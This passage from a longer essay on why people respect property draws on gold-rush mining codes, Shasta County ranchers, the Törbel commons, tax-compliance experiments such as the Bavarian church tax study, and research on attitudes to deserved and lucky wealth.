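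Nichols and Thrasher read their results as support for Hume. In *Further towards a theory of the emergence of property*, Wilson (2013) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from laboratory experiments, arguing that property rules grow out of what people already know to be right, in particular that nobody should suffer an undeserved loss. The two views can be combined. Convention may decide who owns a fish, while a more general moral sense condemns taking it from its owner and limits which conventions people will accept. Judgments about ownership also seem to change with age. In a conference poster, *Do Children Judge Ownership Transgressions to be Conventional or Moral Violations?*, Noles and McDermott (2017) reported that young children treated breaches of ownership rules as moral wrongs, while older children saw the rules as more conventional.

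The objection to retrospective rules could help an owner like Norway. Many people might accept a government changing the convention to restrict future foreign purchases of shares. More people might think it wrong to confiscate shares that Norway had bought under the old rules, and that would raise the outside cost of taking. But judgments about fish and strawberries are weak evidence of how voters would react to a confiscation.

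### Ideas, shares and fortunes

These experiments mostly use physical objects, such as toys, clay and mugs. Each object has a simple history, and if one person takes it, another has to go without.

Copying an idea, unlike taking an object, leaves the original where it was. Children still begin to apply ownership to ideas at five or six, according to Nancekivell, Millar and colleagues in *Ownership rights*. Darcy, Karabegovic and Mercier (2025) cite several studies in which people judged infringing intellectual property to be less wrong than stealing physical property, and they think this leniency probably contributes to low compliance with the law. They also note that anti-piracy enforcement does not seem to reduce software piracy.

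The economists Joy Buchanan and Bart Wilson ran a laboratory economy in which participants could create goods that others could copy. Buchanan recounts in Economist Writing Every Day's *Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* (2023) that participants who had never had legal protection for their creations did not call copying theft. Econlib's *everyone take copies*, which takes its title from one of the players' conversations, describes a later experiment by the same pair that also included "seeds" only one player could have at a time. The players may have been generous about copying partly because creators still got credit for discs that others passed around without permission, as Economist Writing Every Day's *Summary of You Wouldn’t Steal a Car* (2026) notes. These findings suggest that respect for intellectual property depends more on law and habit than respect for a toy bus does.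 They are weaker evidence about patents, where the infringer may be a company and the invention may have been very expensive to develop.

Shares are intangible, like ideas, but if a government seizes them, the owner no longer has them, as with seeds. Nobody saw a first holder pick them up, but their history is on record. If Friedman and colleagues are right that children reason about an object's past, and adults do the same, a share register could support the same intuition about ownership. The endowment effect probably helps less, since investors hold many shares only for their return and would sell them at the right price.

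Blake and Harris also point out that research on children had concentrated on single objects, leaving open how they think about large collections. They suggest that two- and three-year-olds might accept a gift of stickers as permanent if the giver had more than she needed. In Nichols and Thrasher's study, adults were more willing to accept someone taking food when it was plentiful. Neither case is about taking from a rich owner, since the first involves a gift and the second involves food that is plentiful for everyone. But both suggest that an owner's claim may weaken when losing the thing would hardly hurt him. If so, people may have less respect for a very large fortune, whatever they think of how its owner earned it.

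## Property among people with no state to enforce it

California's gold miners had hardly any law to protect property worth far more than mugs or toy buses. After James Marshall found gold at a sawmill in January 1848, miners were soon making about $20 a day, while soldiers earned $7 a month and deserted in large numbers. The military governor abolished the Mexican mining laws that February without replacing them, and until 1866 every miner was legally a trespasser on federal land. Yet Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, reports little violence in 1848, although nearly every miner carried a gun.

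### Umbeck's armed miners

The economist John Umbeck wanted to explain why miners began dividing the land into private claims in 1849 and not earlier. His model starts with what happens when nobody can keep newcomers out. Suppose L men dig on a gravel bar and each finds 20 − L dollars of gold a day, because they get in each other's way. Each could earn $8 a day elsewhere. (The numbers are invented.) A single owner would do best with six men. They would find $14 each, which leaves

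6 × (14 − 8) = $36

a day after wages. If anyone may dig, men keep arriving as long as they can make more than $8. Twelve men end up on the bar, each makes exactly $8, and the $36 has disappeared.

In Umbeck's account of the California gold rush, the first miners gain by agreeing to keep others out, and they gain more on richer ground. Richer ground also takes more effort to divide and defend, but Umbeck assumes that this effort rises more slowly than the gain. Miners should therefore create claims once the land is valuable enough. In 1848, when there were at most 10,000 miners and they could move upstream, Umbeck found no agreement that gave anyone his own plot. By the end of 1849, California had about 107,000 people, and miners were holding meetings, measuring out claims and making rules.

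Umbeck explained the amount of land each man got in terms of force, and called a later article *Might Makes Rights* (1981). In Umbeck's model, as McDowell explains in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same* (2012), miners can spend their time either digging or fighting for more ground. A miner stops fighting when more land is no longer worth the lost digging time. Since all the miners can foresee the result, they skip the fight and write the same division into their rules. Umbeck assumed that armed men are about equally able to shoot each other, so the larger group would win any dispute.

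His evidence was nearly 200 camp agreements, all of which miners had adopted by majority vote. On one river bar, the first arrivals had taken large claims before many more people arrived. The newcomers called a meeting and voted to cut claims to forty feet, and the earlier holders could not resist. Everyone then picked a claim in order of arrival until the ground ran out.

This is a strategic explanation, in which a miner respects his neighbour's claim because the neighbour is armed and has friends.

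### Shared ideas of fairness

In *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions*, Zerbe and Anderson (2001) argue that Umbeck left out culture. American miners already believed in equality, respect for property and reward in proportion to work. These beliefs gave them focal points when they had to agree on rules quickly. Newcomers accepted the rules because they thought they were fair and believed that a majority should decide.

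Zerbe and Anderson also object that Americans almost never fought each other over claims. This does little to weaken Umbeck's argument, because his miners make rules precisely to avoid fighting. McDowell makes the better objection that a man cannot weigh the risk of dying in a gunfight against a few hours of digging. Without this comparison, Umbeck's model no longer predicts any particular claim size. She adds, citing Karen Clay and Gavin Wright, that two-thirds of Umbeck's codes date from after the gold rush proper.

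People also do not always make agreements that would benefit them. During California's squatter wars of the 1850s and 1860s, land titles were extremely uncertain. Clay (2005), in *Anarchy, Property Rights, and Violence*, notes that people could have reduced the harm with enforceable contracts but rarely did.

What happened on the crowded river bar is also hard to explain by force alone. Many men still had no claim after the vote. They had just helped outvote the holders and could have demanded even smaller claims or a lottery, but apparently they accepted that whoever came first should choose first.

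McDowell doubts that American values explain much, though. Americans back east thought it fair to own land they never used, but the miners did not allow this. Miners who knew nothing about California have made similar rules. In the Brazilian Amazon in the 1980s, miners marked out plots five or ten metres square and could lose them by not working them. McDowell thinks the geology matters most, because one man with simple tools can reach surface gold and nobody can keep the crowds away from it.

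According to *Efficiency and/or Fairness?*, the codes kept mining open to many people but also reflected economic pressure to mine on a larger scale.

### Rules for taking over a claim

Miners had much less than full ownership. McDowell compares an early claim, which a miner held by leaving a pick or shovel on it, to an armchair at Starbucks. A customer who leaves his coat on the chair can fetch another coffee, but if he stays away too long, someone else will sit down.

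Clay and Wright (2012), in *Gold Rush Legacy*, describe 52 mining camp codes from 1850 to 1852. All of them limited the size of a claim, 47 limited how many a man could hold, and 42 required him to work it. At Jackass Gulch, a miner who left his claim for five days when there was enough water to work it lost it, unless he was sick or had another good excuse. Another man could then take over, or "jump", the claim. Jumping was the most common way to get a claim.

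Clay and Wright explain this by the way men searched for gold. Most claims were poor, so a miner usually dug just long enough to find that out and then looked for a better one. He expected to be a newcomer somewhere else soon. Men without claims could also vote at the meetings, and they had no reason to let early arrivals keep the whole district. *Order Without Law?* (2004) concludes that the codes dealt as much with jumpers' rights as with holders' rights, and that the result was chronic insecurity and litigation.

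This helps to explain why the camps were peaceful, since a man who wanted ground could often wait for somebody to leave. It is less encouraging for a distant owner like Norway, which wants to hold assets for decades. Miners elsewhere have shown little respect for distant owners. In 2001, about 68,000 people in Indonesia were digging on land that belonged to mining companies. One of these companies, Aurora Gold, pulled out that January with a loss of $42 million. An earlier government had sent soldiers and police to remove such miners, but its democratic successor was unwilling to do so.

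### What protected a claim in use

Robert Sugden's theory that order emerges because people want to avoid damaging fights seems to fit the gold-mining camps well. *Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines* tested the theory against eyewitness accounts. It concludes that miners left claims alone because they could reasonably predict that a holder would defend his rights, and that stability did not depend on norms.

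Stewart (2009), in *Cooperation when N is large*, gives norms a larger role. In his model, enforcing claims takes time that miners could spend digging, so each would rather leave it to others. He predicted that miners would enforce claims together only where they had norms of cooperation, and that these norms would work less well in large or very productive camps. Letters, diaries and memoirs from 25 camps supported his predictions. The two findings are compatible if a holder could usually deter one claim jumper by himself but needed help against several.

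The anthropologist David Cleary, whose work McDowell draws on, spent two years among the Brazilian miners. He found that even rich and unscrupulous men very rarely seized a claim that someone was using. A man who did would have had to deal with the police and with the holder's friends and relatives. Labourers would also have refused to work for him, shops would have refused him credit, and neighbours would not have lent him fuel or spare parts. Such reactions from other people can deter a man who would easily win a fight with the holder.

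Where there is no state to enforce them, property claims depend on the neighbours siding with the holder. Cleary describes a miner of Japanese descent who had claimed a large area with a faked document. A group pistol-whipped him and threw him off his claim, and the other miners did not support him.

### Who the rules left out

American miners applied their rules mainly to each other. McDowell reports that they drove Native Californians, Spanish speakers and Chinese from the mines, and that individual Americans stole claims from them. Eight of the 52 early codes restricted foreign miners. In April 1850, the state imposed a tax of $20 a month on every miner who was not a citizen. After merchants and newspaper editors protested, legislators repealed the tax in 1851 and brought it back at a lower rate in 1852. The merchants presumably wanted to keep their customers, so the business foreign miners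 brought may have helped them more than anyone's sense of fairness did.

American miners did not respect the claims of Mexicans, who worked too, so they cannot have consistently believed that work earns a claim. Lawyers at the time pointed out that the rule that a miner had to work his claim to keep it was also a principle of Spanish and Mexican mining law. The shared values that Zerbe and Anderson describe may well have helped Americans trust each other, but they did not protect outsiders.

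Outsiders also had trouble getting anyone else to punish people who stole from them. California law barred Native people from testifying against whites, and in 1854 the state's supreme court extended the ban to Chinese people in *People v. Hall*. If a white man took a Chinese miner's claim, neither the miner nor any Chinese witness could testify against him.

Native Californians suffered most. In early 1848, Marshall's employer, John Sutter, still promised local Indians $200 a year in goods if they left his cattle and crops alone. Settlers soon outnumbered the Indians and had less reason to make such bargains. California's Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in the late 1840s to about 30,000 around 1870, through disease, hunger and killing. The state did little to regulate mining claims, but it compensated miners for the cost of fighting Indians.

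Miners elsewhere have excluded outsiders too. At Mount Kare in Papua New Guinea in 1988, local miners tolerated highlanders from farther away as long as they worked abandoned holes, but did not let whites dig at all.

### Stray cattle in Shasta County

In the early 1980s, the legal scholar Robert Ellickson went to Shasta County, in northern California, to study quarrels about stray cattle, which he describes in *Order without Law* (1991). The county had two legal rules. In "closed range", a rancher had to pay for damage his cattle did on a neighbour's land. In "open range", he usually had to pay only if the neighbour had put up a proper fence.

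Ellickson found that people mostly ignored the law, though he had expected them to start from whichever rule applied and bargain from there. Many also misunderstood it. For example, they commonly believed that a driver who hit a cow in open range always had to pay for it, although the driver could win in court if the rancher had been careless. Nearly everyone agreed that a good neighbour keeps his cattle off other people's land and makes up for any damage, whatever the legal rule.

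These neighbours dealt with each other for years over cattle, fences, water and borrowed equipment. Ellickson found that each kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. A man who put up with a stray heifer for a few days might get help with his fence later. People rarely offered money for small damage, because paying seemed unneighbourly. They preferred to repay favours in kind and keep the account roughly even.

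If someone let his debts grow, his neighbours responded in steps. They began with a polite telephone call. If that failed, they complained about him to other people, and such gossip can hurt a man who expects to live among them for decades. Next they might threaten to harm his animal or drive it somewhere inconvenient, and a few did so. Some then asked for money, but very few hired a lawyer or sued.

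Gossip did not work on everyone. One large rancher, whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis, repeatedly let his cattle wander onto other people's land. His neighbours eventually turned to the county, which declared the area closed range in 1973.

Shasta County did have a government, and its residents did not need gossip to establish who owned a ranch. Ellickson also limited his theory to what he called close-knit groups, in which information spreads easily and most members have some informal power over the others. He predicted that such groups would develop norms that benefit their members. His theory does not predict that these norms will benefit outsiders or people who have no power over their neighbours.

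### The alp at Törbel

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that people had managed together, some of them for centuries. One of her cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990) is Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people that owns a summer pasture in common. Under a rule from 1517, a villager may graze only as many cows there as he can feed through the winter, so he cannot buy extra cows in spring just to take more of the shared grass.

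The rule is easy to monitor. The villagers count the cows as soon as they reach the pasture, because each family's share of the cheese depends on the number it sent. A local official fines anyone who sends too many and keeps half of the fine, which gives him a reason to check.

Ostrom compared lasting commons with ones that had failed and proposed eight design principles:

1. Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
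2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is in proportion to what they contribute.
3. Most users can help to change the rules.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
6. Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
7. The government lets users make their own rules.
8. Large systems have several levels of organisation, each handling its own problems.

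A small fine can be enough because most users are willing to follow the rules as long as others do. Catching an offender reassures them that they are not the only ones complying. As in a convention, people comply because they expect others to, but here they pay someone to check that others do.

The first principle also lets a group exclude newcomers. In 1483, Törbel's villagers agreed that an outsider who bought land in the village would get no right to the common pasture. The seventh principle depends on strong parties leaving weaker ones alone, since any modern government could overrule a village. Ostrom treats this restraint as a condition for success but does not try to explain it. Governments may hold back because they have little to gain from an alpine pasture.

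### Holders who could do nothing in return

Most people whose property these rules protected could help or hurt each other, and could keep at least some outsiders away. The villagers and ranchers also dealt with the same fairly small group for years, but many of the miners were strangers who soon moved on. Long acquaintance therefore does not seem essential when people are about equally strong and each expects to need the rule himself.

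Under the miners' rules, a sick miner was the closest thing to a helpless holder. He could neither work his claim nor defend it, but the codes at Jackass Gulch and Kelsey let him keep it. The exception may have been made out of kindness, but healthy miners also had a selfish reason to vote for it, since any of them might be ill the following month. A miner who left his shovel to hold his place while he was away benefited in the same way.

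The creatures Hume imagined are permanently weak, and no strong man expects to become one of them. Native Californians in the gold fields came closest to that position, and the miners' rules did almost nothing for them.

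## Legitimacy as a reason to comply: evidence from taxes

Legitimacy might protect the weak better than the miners' conventions did, because a man who believes a claim is rightful has a reason to honour it even if the claimant can neither help nor hurt him. Taxes are a good way to measure how strong that reason is, because paying them costs money and researchers can sometimes find out what a person owed, what he paid, and how likely the authorities were to catch him if he cheated. The taxpayer is in the taker's position, since he controls money that the law assigns to the state.

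### Why people might obey without being made to

The German sociologist Max Weber argued in the early twentieth century that rulers who want to stay in power try to build belief in their right to command, because habit, fear and self-interest are too unreliable. He described three grounds for this belief: long tradition, a leader's extraordinary qualities, and properly enacted rules. Modern tax offices rely mainly on the third. A taxpayer who believes that properly enacted rules are binding pays because he regards the tax law as valid, even if he thinks the rate is too high.

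Tom Tyler, whose Chicago survey Hodgson cites, tried to explain where such beliefs come from. He found that people judge authorities largely by their procedures, such as whether officials listen and seem neutral. Someone who loses a dispute with the tax office may therefore still accept its authority if he thinks he got a fair hearing.

The political scientist Margaret Levi called tax payment "quasi-voluntary" in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), because people choose to pay but the state punishes those it catches not paying. Levi argues that they keep choosing to pay as long as they think the government keeps its side of the bargain and other people pay too. When they think the bargain is unfair, many may refuse, as many did with Britain's poll tax in 1990. Their willingness to pay therefore depends partly on legitimacy and partly on convention. Like the herders in Törbel, honest taxpayers want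 to know that they are not the only ones complying, so penalties matter to them too.

### What a selfish taxpayer would do

In 1972, the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo modelled tax evasion as a gamble. Suppose a man earns €40,000 and owes €10,000 in tax. The tax office audits 2 percent of people, and an audit always uncovers hidden income. Anyone it catches must pay the tax plus a penalty of the same size. If the man pays honestly, he keeps €30,000. If he hides everything, he expects

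0.98 × 40,000 + 0.02 × 20,000 = €39,600.

More generally, if p is the probability of an audit and f is the penalty per euro of evaded tax, each euro he evades costs him p(1 + f) on average, so evasion is profitable on average whenever p(1 + f) is less than 1. With f = 1, the tax office would have to audit half the population to stop evasion from being profitable on average. The taxpayer in Allingham and Sandmo's model dislikes risk, so he may hide only part of his income, but he will always hide some of it if evasion is profitable on average.

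In the inequality R + O + I > G, the gain G is the €10,000 he could keep. The state is the owner here, so R, the cost the owner imposes, is the €400 he can expect to lose in repayment and penalties. He will pay only if O and I together are worth more than €9,600 to him.

Audit rates are often low, yet most people pay their taxes. The IRS, the American tax authority, projected that about 85 percent of the taxes due for 2022 were paid voluntarily and on time, based mostly on audits from 2014 to 2016. If conscience explained all of this compliance, people's aversion to cheating would have to be enormous.

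### Most people have little chance to cheat

There is a less flattering explanation. Employers tell the tax office what they pay their workers, and banks tell it how much interest their customers earn. The tax office can compare these reports with people's tax returns, so the risk of getting caught is much higher than the audit rate. If the man above had a 95 percent chance of getting caught, he would expect only

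0.05 × 40,000 + 0.95 × 20,000 = €21,000

from hiding his wages. He would pay even if he had no conscience at all.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, tested this explanation on a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. A random half got a thorough audit and the other half got none. The audits showed that evasion was close to zero for income that an employer, bank or other third party had reported, but substantial for income people reported themselves. Overall evasion was modest because third parties reported most income. The following year, random members of both groups received letters threatening an audit. The threats and the earlier audits led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on income third parties reported.

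American data show a similar contrast. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, taxpayers report wages with 99 percent accuracy but misreport about 55 percent of income for which the IRS gets little or no outside information. People who dislike paying tax may be more likely to choose self-employment, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

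Americans still report almost half of this hard-to-check income. In the example above, a selfish taxpayer would report hardly any of it. Conscience may explain part of the difference, but so may fear of an audit. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2014) cites surveys suggesting that people tend to overestimate how likely an audit is. To separate conscience from fear, researchers need a tax that nobody enforces and taxpayers who know it isn't enforced.

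### A tax that nobody enforced

The Protestant church in one metropolitan area of Bavaria collected such a tax. The law required members to pay the local church between €5 and €100 a year, depending on their income, on top of a much larger church tax collected by the state. Each May the church wrote to ask them to work out what they owed and transfer it. It was entitled to check their incomes against state tax records but had never done so. It also kept payments private, so a member who paid nothing had little reason to fear gossip. R and O were therefore both close to zero.

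Dwenger and colleagues matched the church's payment records with the state's income records to see whether each member had paid what he owed. The table shows what members did in 2012 after receiving the church's usual letter.

| Payment | Share of members |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% |
| Something, but less than they owed | 6% |
| Exactly what they owed | 12% |
| More than they owed | 9% |

About 21 percent paid at least what they owed. The church treated any excess as a donation, and those who overpaid gave on average 47 percent more than they owed.

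Perhaps these people wrongly believed that someone would check. To test this, the researchers sent some members a letter stating plainly that the church did not verify anyone's income. Those who had paid in full the year before did not significantly change what they paid. Those who had underpaid now paid slightly less, which suggests that members read the letter and believed it.

Charity is a more serious alternative to legitimacy as an explanation, since the church advertised its good works. But Dwenger and colleagues note that large fundraising campaigns usually get a response from only 2 to 5 percent of people, while 27 percent of these members paid something. Payments also clustered sharply at the exact amount each person owed, which a generous person has no obvious reason to give. The researchers conclude that many of these members felt a duty to obey the law. They think guilt fits less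 well, because people trying to avoid it would be careful not to pay too little but would not mind paying slightly too much. In fact, payments slightly above the amount owed were about as uncommon as payments slightly below it.

This is good but not conclusive evidence that people feel a duty to comply. Someone who wants to give the church something has to choose an amount, and the tax schedule supplies an obvious one, so the bill may have been partly a focal point for donors.

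### Threats, thanks and a shorter letter

The researchers also tested whether letters could change what people paid. Some members received a letter saying that the church would check 10, 20 or 50 percent of them. Among members who had underpaid the year before, those who received this letter were almost 30 percent more likely to increase their payments than those told that there would be no checks. But the average share of their tax left unpaid fell by only about 3 percent, because most still paid nothing. The three audit rates had similar effects. Another letter said that the church would check half of those who paid €10 or less and nobody who paid more. Payments just above €10 then became much more common.

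Dwenger and colleagues found that none of the threats to check a fixed share of members had a significant effect on those who had already paid in full. This is reassuring, because some economists and psychologists have worried that threats weaken people's moral motives. Duty might no longer motivate a person to pay if everyone else could assume that he paid out of fear.

A shorter letter that put the legal duty, the deadline and the amounts on the front page reduced underpayment by about as much as the threats did. Some of the 73 percent who paid nothing had probably not read the old letter properly, so they had never weighed their duty to pay against the money. It is therefore wrong to infer that all of them would feel almost no guilt about not paying.

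The researchers also offered some members a reward for paying at least €5: their names in a thank-you advertisement in local newspapers, entry into a lottery for €250 or €1,000, or both. People who had overpaid before became more likely to increase their payments, while people who had underpaid became less likely to. J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, which summarises a later version of the study, reports a 16 percent drop for the underpayers. The researchers suggest that thanking people for a tax makes it seem voluntary, which encourages those who see their payment as a donation but gives evaders an excuse not to pay.

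Two further letters appealed to members' conscience or sense of what was normal. One said that the tax funded the work of their own parish, and the other said that people who paid had given €31 on average. Neither clearly changed what people paid.

### Do moral appeals work elsewhere?

Governments have tried similar letters in many countries. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2025) combined the results of around 70 such experiments. About a quarter of the taxpayers complied without any message. A simple reminder raised this by 2.7 percentage points. Adding a moral appeal to the reminder raised it by another 1.4 points, while adding a threat instead raised it by another 3.2.

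In a group of 1,000 taxpayers, about 250 would comply without a letter, 277 after a plain reminder, 291 after a reminder with a moral appeal, and 309 after a reminder with a threat. The effect of moral appeals is somewhat uncertain because an earlier version of Antinyan and Asatryan's analysis, based on 45 trials, found them ineffective on average.

Conscience may still matter a good deal despite these results, because the trials measure how much a letter can increase I, not how large I already was. A letter telling a man that tax evasion is wrong will not change his behaviour if he already thought so. *Tax Morale* (2014), a review of non-financial motives for paying tax, concludes that these motives matter, but that there is less evidence on how governments can use them to raise revenue.

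The emphasis of an appeal may also matter. In a survey experiment, Doerrenberg and Peichl (2017) found that people said they were more willing to pay tax honestly after a message about reciprocity than after one about social norms. This fits Levi's view that taxpayers see themselves as part of a bargain. But the experiment measured only what people said, and the church's appeal to local benefits had no clear effect on actual payments.

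People who trust the government more also seem more willing to accept higher taxes. *The Widening Gap in Tax Attitudes* (2026) found this pattern in survey answers from both before and after the COVID-19 pandemic. After the pandemic, people in richer households also became more willing to accept higher taxes than those in poorer ones. One interpretation in the study is that a norm of paying tax, previously shared by people at all income levels, had weakened.

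This is roughly what Tyler and Levi would expect, but it is weak evidence that trust makes people pay. People who benefit most from public spending may both trust the government and support higher taxes. Survey respondents can also accept a tax increase without having to pay it.

### How large is the inner cost?

The Bavarian experiment gives a rough estimate of I for small sums. About a fifth of members paid in full although nobody would check or find out. Their I was at least as large as the bill, which was never more than €100. Some would probably have paid much more, but the experiment cannot show how much. Most of the others either had an I smaller than the bill or had not thought about it.

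The American figures include much larger sums, and people misreport more than half of the income that is hard to check, despite some risk of an audit. So a sizeable minority will pay tens of euros out of conscience, but there is no good evidence here that most people would pay thousands.

Members could also avoid liability by leaving the church, but only about 1 percent did so each year, and most members rarely attended services. Dwenger and colleagues point out that church members in Denmark evaded no less tax than other people once researchers accounted for how much of each person's income third parties reported. The Bavarian taxpayers were therefore probably not unusually honest, but they may have felt more loyalty to their church than other people feel to a tax office.

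### From paying tax to leaving property alone

Tax compliance may understate how reluctant people are to take what belongs to others. In the lost-wallet experiment, most employees contacted the owner even when the wallet held a sum close to the highest church tax bill. The two settings differ in many ways, but it seems especially important that a tax evader keeps money he earned and probably thinks of as his own, while an employee who keeps a wallet takes money from a particular, named person. If people dislike giving up what they have, as the mug experiments suggest, paying a tax should be harder than leaving a stranger's money alone.

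In another respect, the tax evidence may be too encouraging. Taxpayers, like the people in Tyler's survey, are much weaker than the state. No tax experiment tests whether a powerful government would respect the property of a weaker owner such as Norway.

Legitimacy could still help Norway indirectly, since officials and judges with a strong sense of legal duty may refuse to carry out a seizure that the law forbids. But if a legislature imposed a special tax on foreign state funds or confiscated their shares, the same sense of duty would incline them to enforce the measure, much as obedience led participants in Milgram's experiments to give strangers what they believed were electric shocks.

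## Deserved and undeserved fortunes

A legislature is more likely to take part of a fortune if voters think the owner did little to deserve it. Norway may be vulnerable to this because, although Norwegians chose to save their oil money instead of spending it, finding oil under their part of the North Sea was luck. An entrepreneur with a smaller fortune might seem more entitled to it, even if he were worse defended in every other way.

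### How beliefs about wealth can make themselves true

Americans and Europeans tend to explain wealth differently. In the World Values Survey, 60 percent of Americans but only 29 percent of Europeans thought the poor could become rich if they tried hard enough. Alesina and Angeletos, in *Fairness and Redistribution*, argue that both groups could be right about their own countries, because beliefs about wealth affect taxes and taxes affect how people become wealthy.

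In their model, people want everyone to keep what they earn through talent and effort, but not what they gain through luck or corruption. The government can see only a person's total income, so it has to tax both parts at the same rate, τ. Let F be the variance of deserved income across the population, which measures how widely it is spread, and N the variance of income from luck. Total unfairness is then

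τ²F + (1 − τ)²N.

A higher tax takes more of what people deserve, which raises the first term, but it also removes more of what they gained by luck, which lowers the second. The fairest rate is

τ = N / (F + N),

which is luck's share of the inequality. If luck accounts for a fifth of it, the fairest tax is 20 percent.

But F itself depends on taxes. People who expect to keep less of their income work and invest less, so differences in talent and effort lead to smaller differences in income. In the simplest version of the model, people make these choices before voters set the tax, and F is proportional to (1 − expected tax)². Suppose F would be 100 without any tax and N is always 16. (The numbers are invented.)

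| Tax people expect | F | N | Fairest tax afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 | 16 | 20% |
| 30% | 49 | 16 | 25% |
| 80% | 4 | 16 | 80% |
| 90% | 1 | 16 | 94% |
| 100% | 0 | 16 | 100% |

If people expect a tax of 20 percent, voters choose 20 percent. If people expect 30, voters choose 25, and the rate drifts back towards 20. If they expect 90, it drifts up to 100. If they expect 80, voters choose 80, but any small disturbance moves the rate away from it, so only 20 and 100 percent are stable. The tax reaches 100 percent only because voters in this version choose it after people have worked, and so can ignore the harm it does to work. In the full model, the higher stable tax is below 100 percent.

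The low-tax country is more unequal, but more of its inequality comes from effort. Its voters are therefore right to think wealth is mostly deserved, and voters in the high-tax country are right to think it is mostly luck. If luck matters enough, the low-tax outcome disappears, which happens in the example once N exceeds 25.

Di Tella and Dubra (2013), in *Fairness and Redistribution, a Comment*, showed that the model can produce two outcomes even when luck plays no role. The existence of two kinds of country is therefore weak evidence for this explanation. In their reply, Alesina, Angeletos and Cozzi (2013) still treated the balance between effort and luck as central to the theory.

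The model also assumes that Americans and Europeans have the same idea of fairness and disagree only about the facts. Researchers can test that by giving both groups the same facts.

### Six dollars for one worker and nothing for the other

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, recruited 1,334 people online to do small tasks and matched them in pairs. One worker in each pair initially got $6 and the other got nothing. About 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians then acted as "spectators", who had no money of their own at stake. Each spectator decided whether to redistribute the money between two real workers.

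Some spectators learned that a lottery had picked the winner, and others that the winner had been more productive. In a third version, a lottery again picked the winner, but the winner lost two dollars for every dollar the spectator gave to the loser. The table gives the percentage of spectators who made the two workers' pay equal.

| Reason for the difference in pay | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
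| Lottery | 53.5 | 78.4 |
| Lottery, with costly redistribution | 58.1 | 76.0 |
| Productivity | 15.3 | 35.6 |

The reason for the inequality mattered a great deal in both countries, but the cost of correcting it had very little effect, even though it reduced equal shares from $3 to $2 each.

Each spectator made only one decision, so the researchers compared the groups to estimate how common each view of fairness was. They estimated that 37.5 percent of Americans and 42.5 percent of Norwegians were meritocrats, who accept inequality that comes from productivity but not from luck, a difference that was not statistically significant. But 29.4 percent of Americans let the lottery winner keep everything, compared with 13.8 percent of Norwegians, and Norwegians were more than twice as likely to share equally whatever the reason for the inequality. So disagreement about the facts cannot fully explain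 the difference between the two countries.

Almås and colleagues use the term "libertarians" for people who let the lottery winner keep everything, and interpret them as believing that people own their earnings however they got them. This view would best protect a lucky owner, but most spectators in both countries rejected it.

In the original experiment, the workers never knew who had won, so nobody lost money he thought was his. In a follow-up, some spectators were told that the workers did know, and this made almost no difference. But the workers also knew from the start that a third person might change their pay, so their expectations were weaker than those of someone who has held a fortune for twenty years.

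Spectators are in the position of bystanders, so their choices are better evidence about O, the outside cost of taking, than about I, the inner cost. A taker stands to gain, so he may easily persuade himself that the man whose money he wants was only lucky. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that people's beliefs about the sources of inequality are biased in their own favour.

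### Luck is more acceptable in some countries

The researchers later extended the experiment to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* gives the average inequality that spectators chose, on a scale where 0 means equal pay and 1 means the winner keeps everything. The average was 0.37 after a lottery, 0.42 after a lottery when redistribution was costly, and 0.68 when the winner had been more productive.

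Norwegian spectators left the least inequality and Chinese spectators the most, according to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck. NHH's *Fair or Unfair?* describes an experiment in which two children did the same task but only one got a reward. In Norway, 62 percent of adults gave the children equal amounts, compared with 19 percent in Shanghai.

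It is hard to know what causes these differences. People may accept inequality because they have always lived with it, or their country may be unequal because they accept it. Either way, an owner cannot assume that foreigners will judge his fortune by the standards of his own country.

### Taxing the rich to compensate everyone else

To learn what leads countries to tax the rich heavily, the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied two centuries of taxes in 20 countries for *Taxing the Rich* (2016). They found that wars fought with mass armies reliably led to high taxes on the rich, while neither high inequality nor giving poor men the vote did. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918, and the British rate rose from about 8 percent to more than 50 percent during the First World War. Countries that stayed out of the war raised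 their top rates much less.

Scheve and Stasavage explain this by a change in the argument for progressive taxes. Before the war, supporters mostly said that the rich could afford to pay more. During the war, they could say that the state was conscripting poor men to fight while rich men stayed at home and profited from military contracts. Taxing the rich, which people called the "conscription of wealth", would compensate for this unequal treatment. The argument was that the state now owed something to everyone else, so people could accept it without believing that the rich had got their money dishonestly before the war.

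The need for money does not by itself explain why governments raised taxes on the rich so much more steeply than on others, and earlier wars had also been expensive without having this effect. A strategic explanation is harder to rule out. Governments needed millions of soldiers and munitions workers to cooperate, and after the Russian Revolution they had reason to fear them. Appeals to fairness may have worked partly because the people making them could strike or mutiny.

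### Does a one-off levy settle the matter?

Compensation can also be a reason to tax companies. Conservative governments in Britain had sold off the telephone, gas, water and electricity companies, and many voters thought the price was too low. Labour promised to tax the resulting gains and did so after winning the 1997 election. To estimate what a company had really been worth, the Treasury multiplied its average annual profit in the first four years after the sale by nine. It then subtracted the sale price and charged 23 percent of the difference. If investors paid £1,000 million for a company that went on to earn £200 million a year, the company owed

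0.23 × (9 × 200 − 1,000) = £184 million.

The levy raised about £5.2 billion, most of which went to help unemployed people find work. It was a poor way to tax the people who had made the gains. An investor who had bought cheap shares and sold them before 1997 paid nothing, while the person who bought them at full price bore part of the tax.

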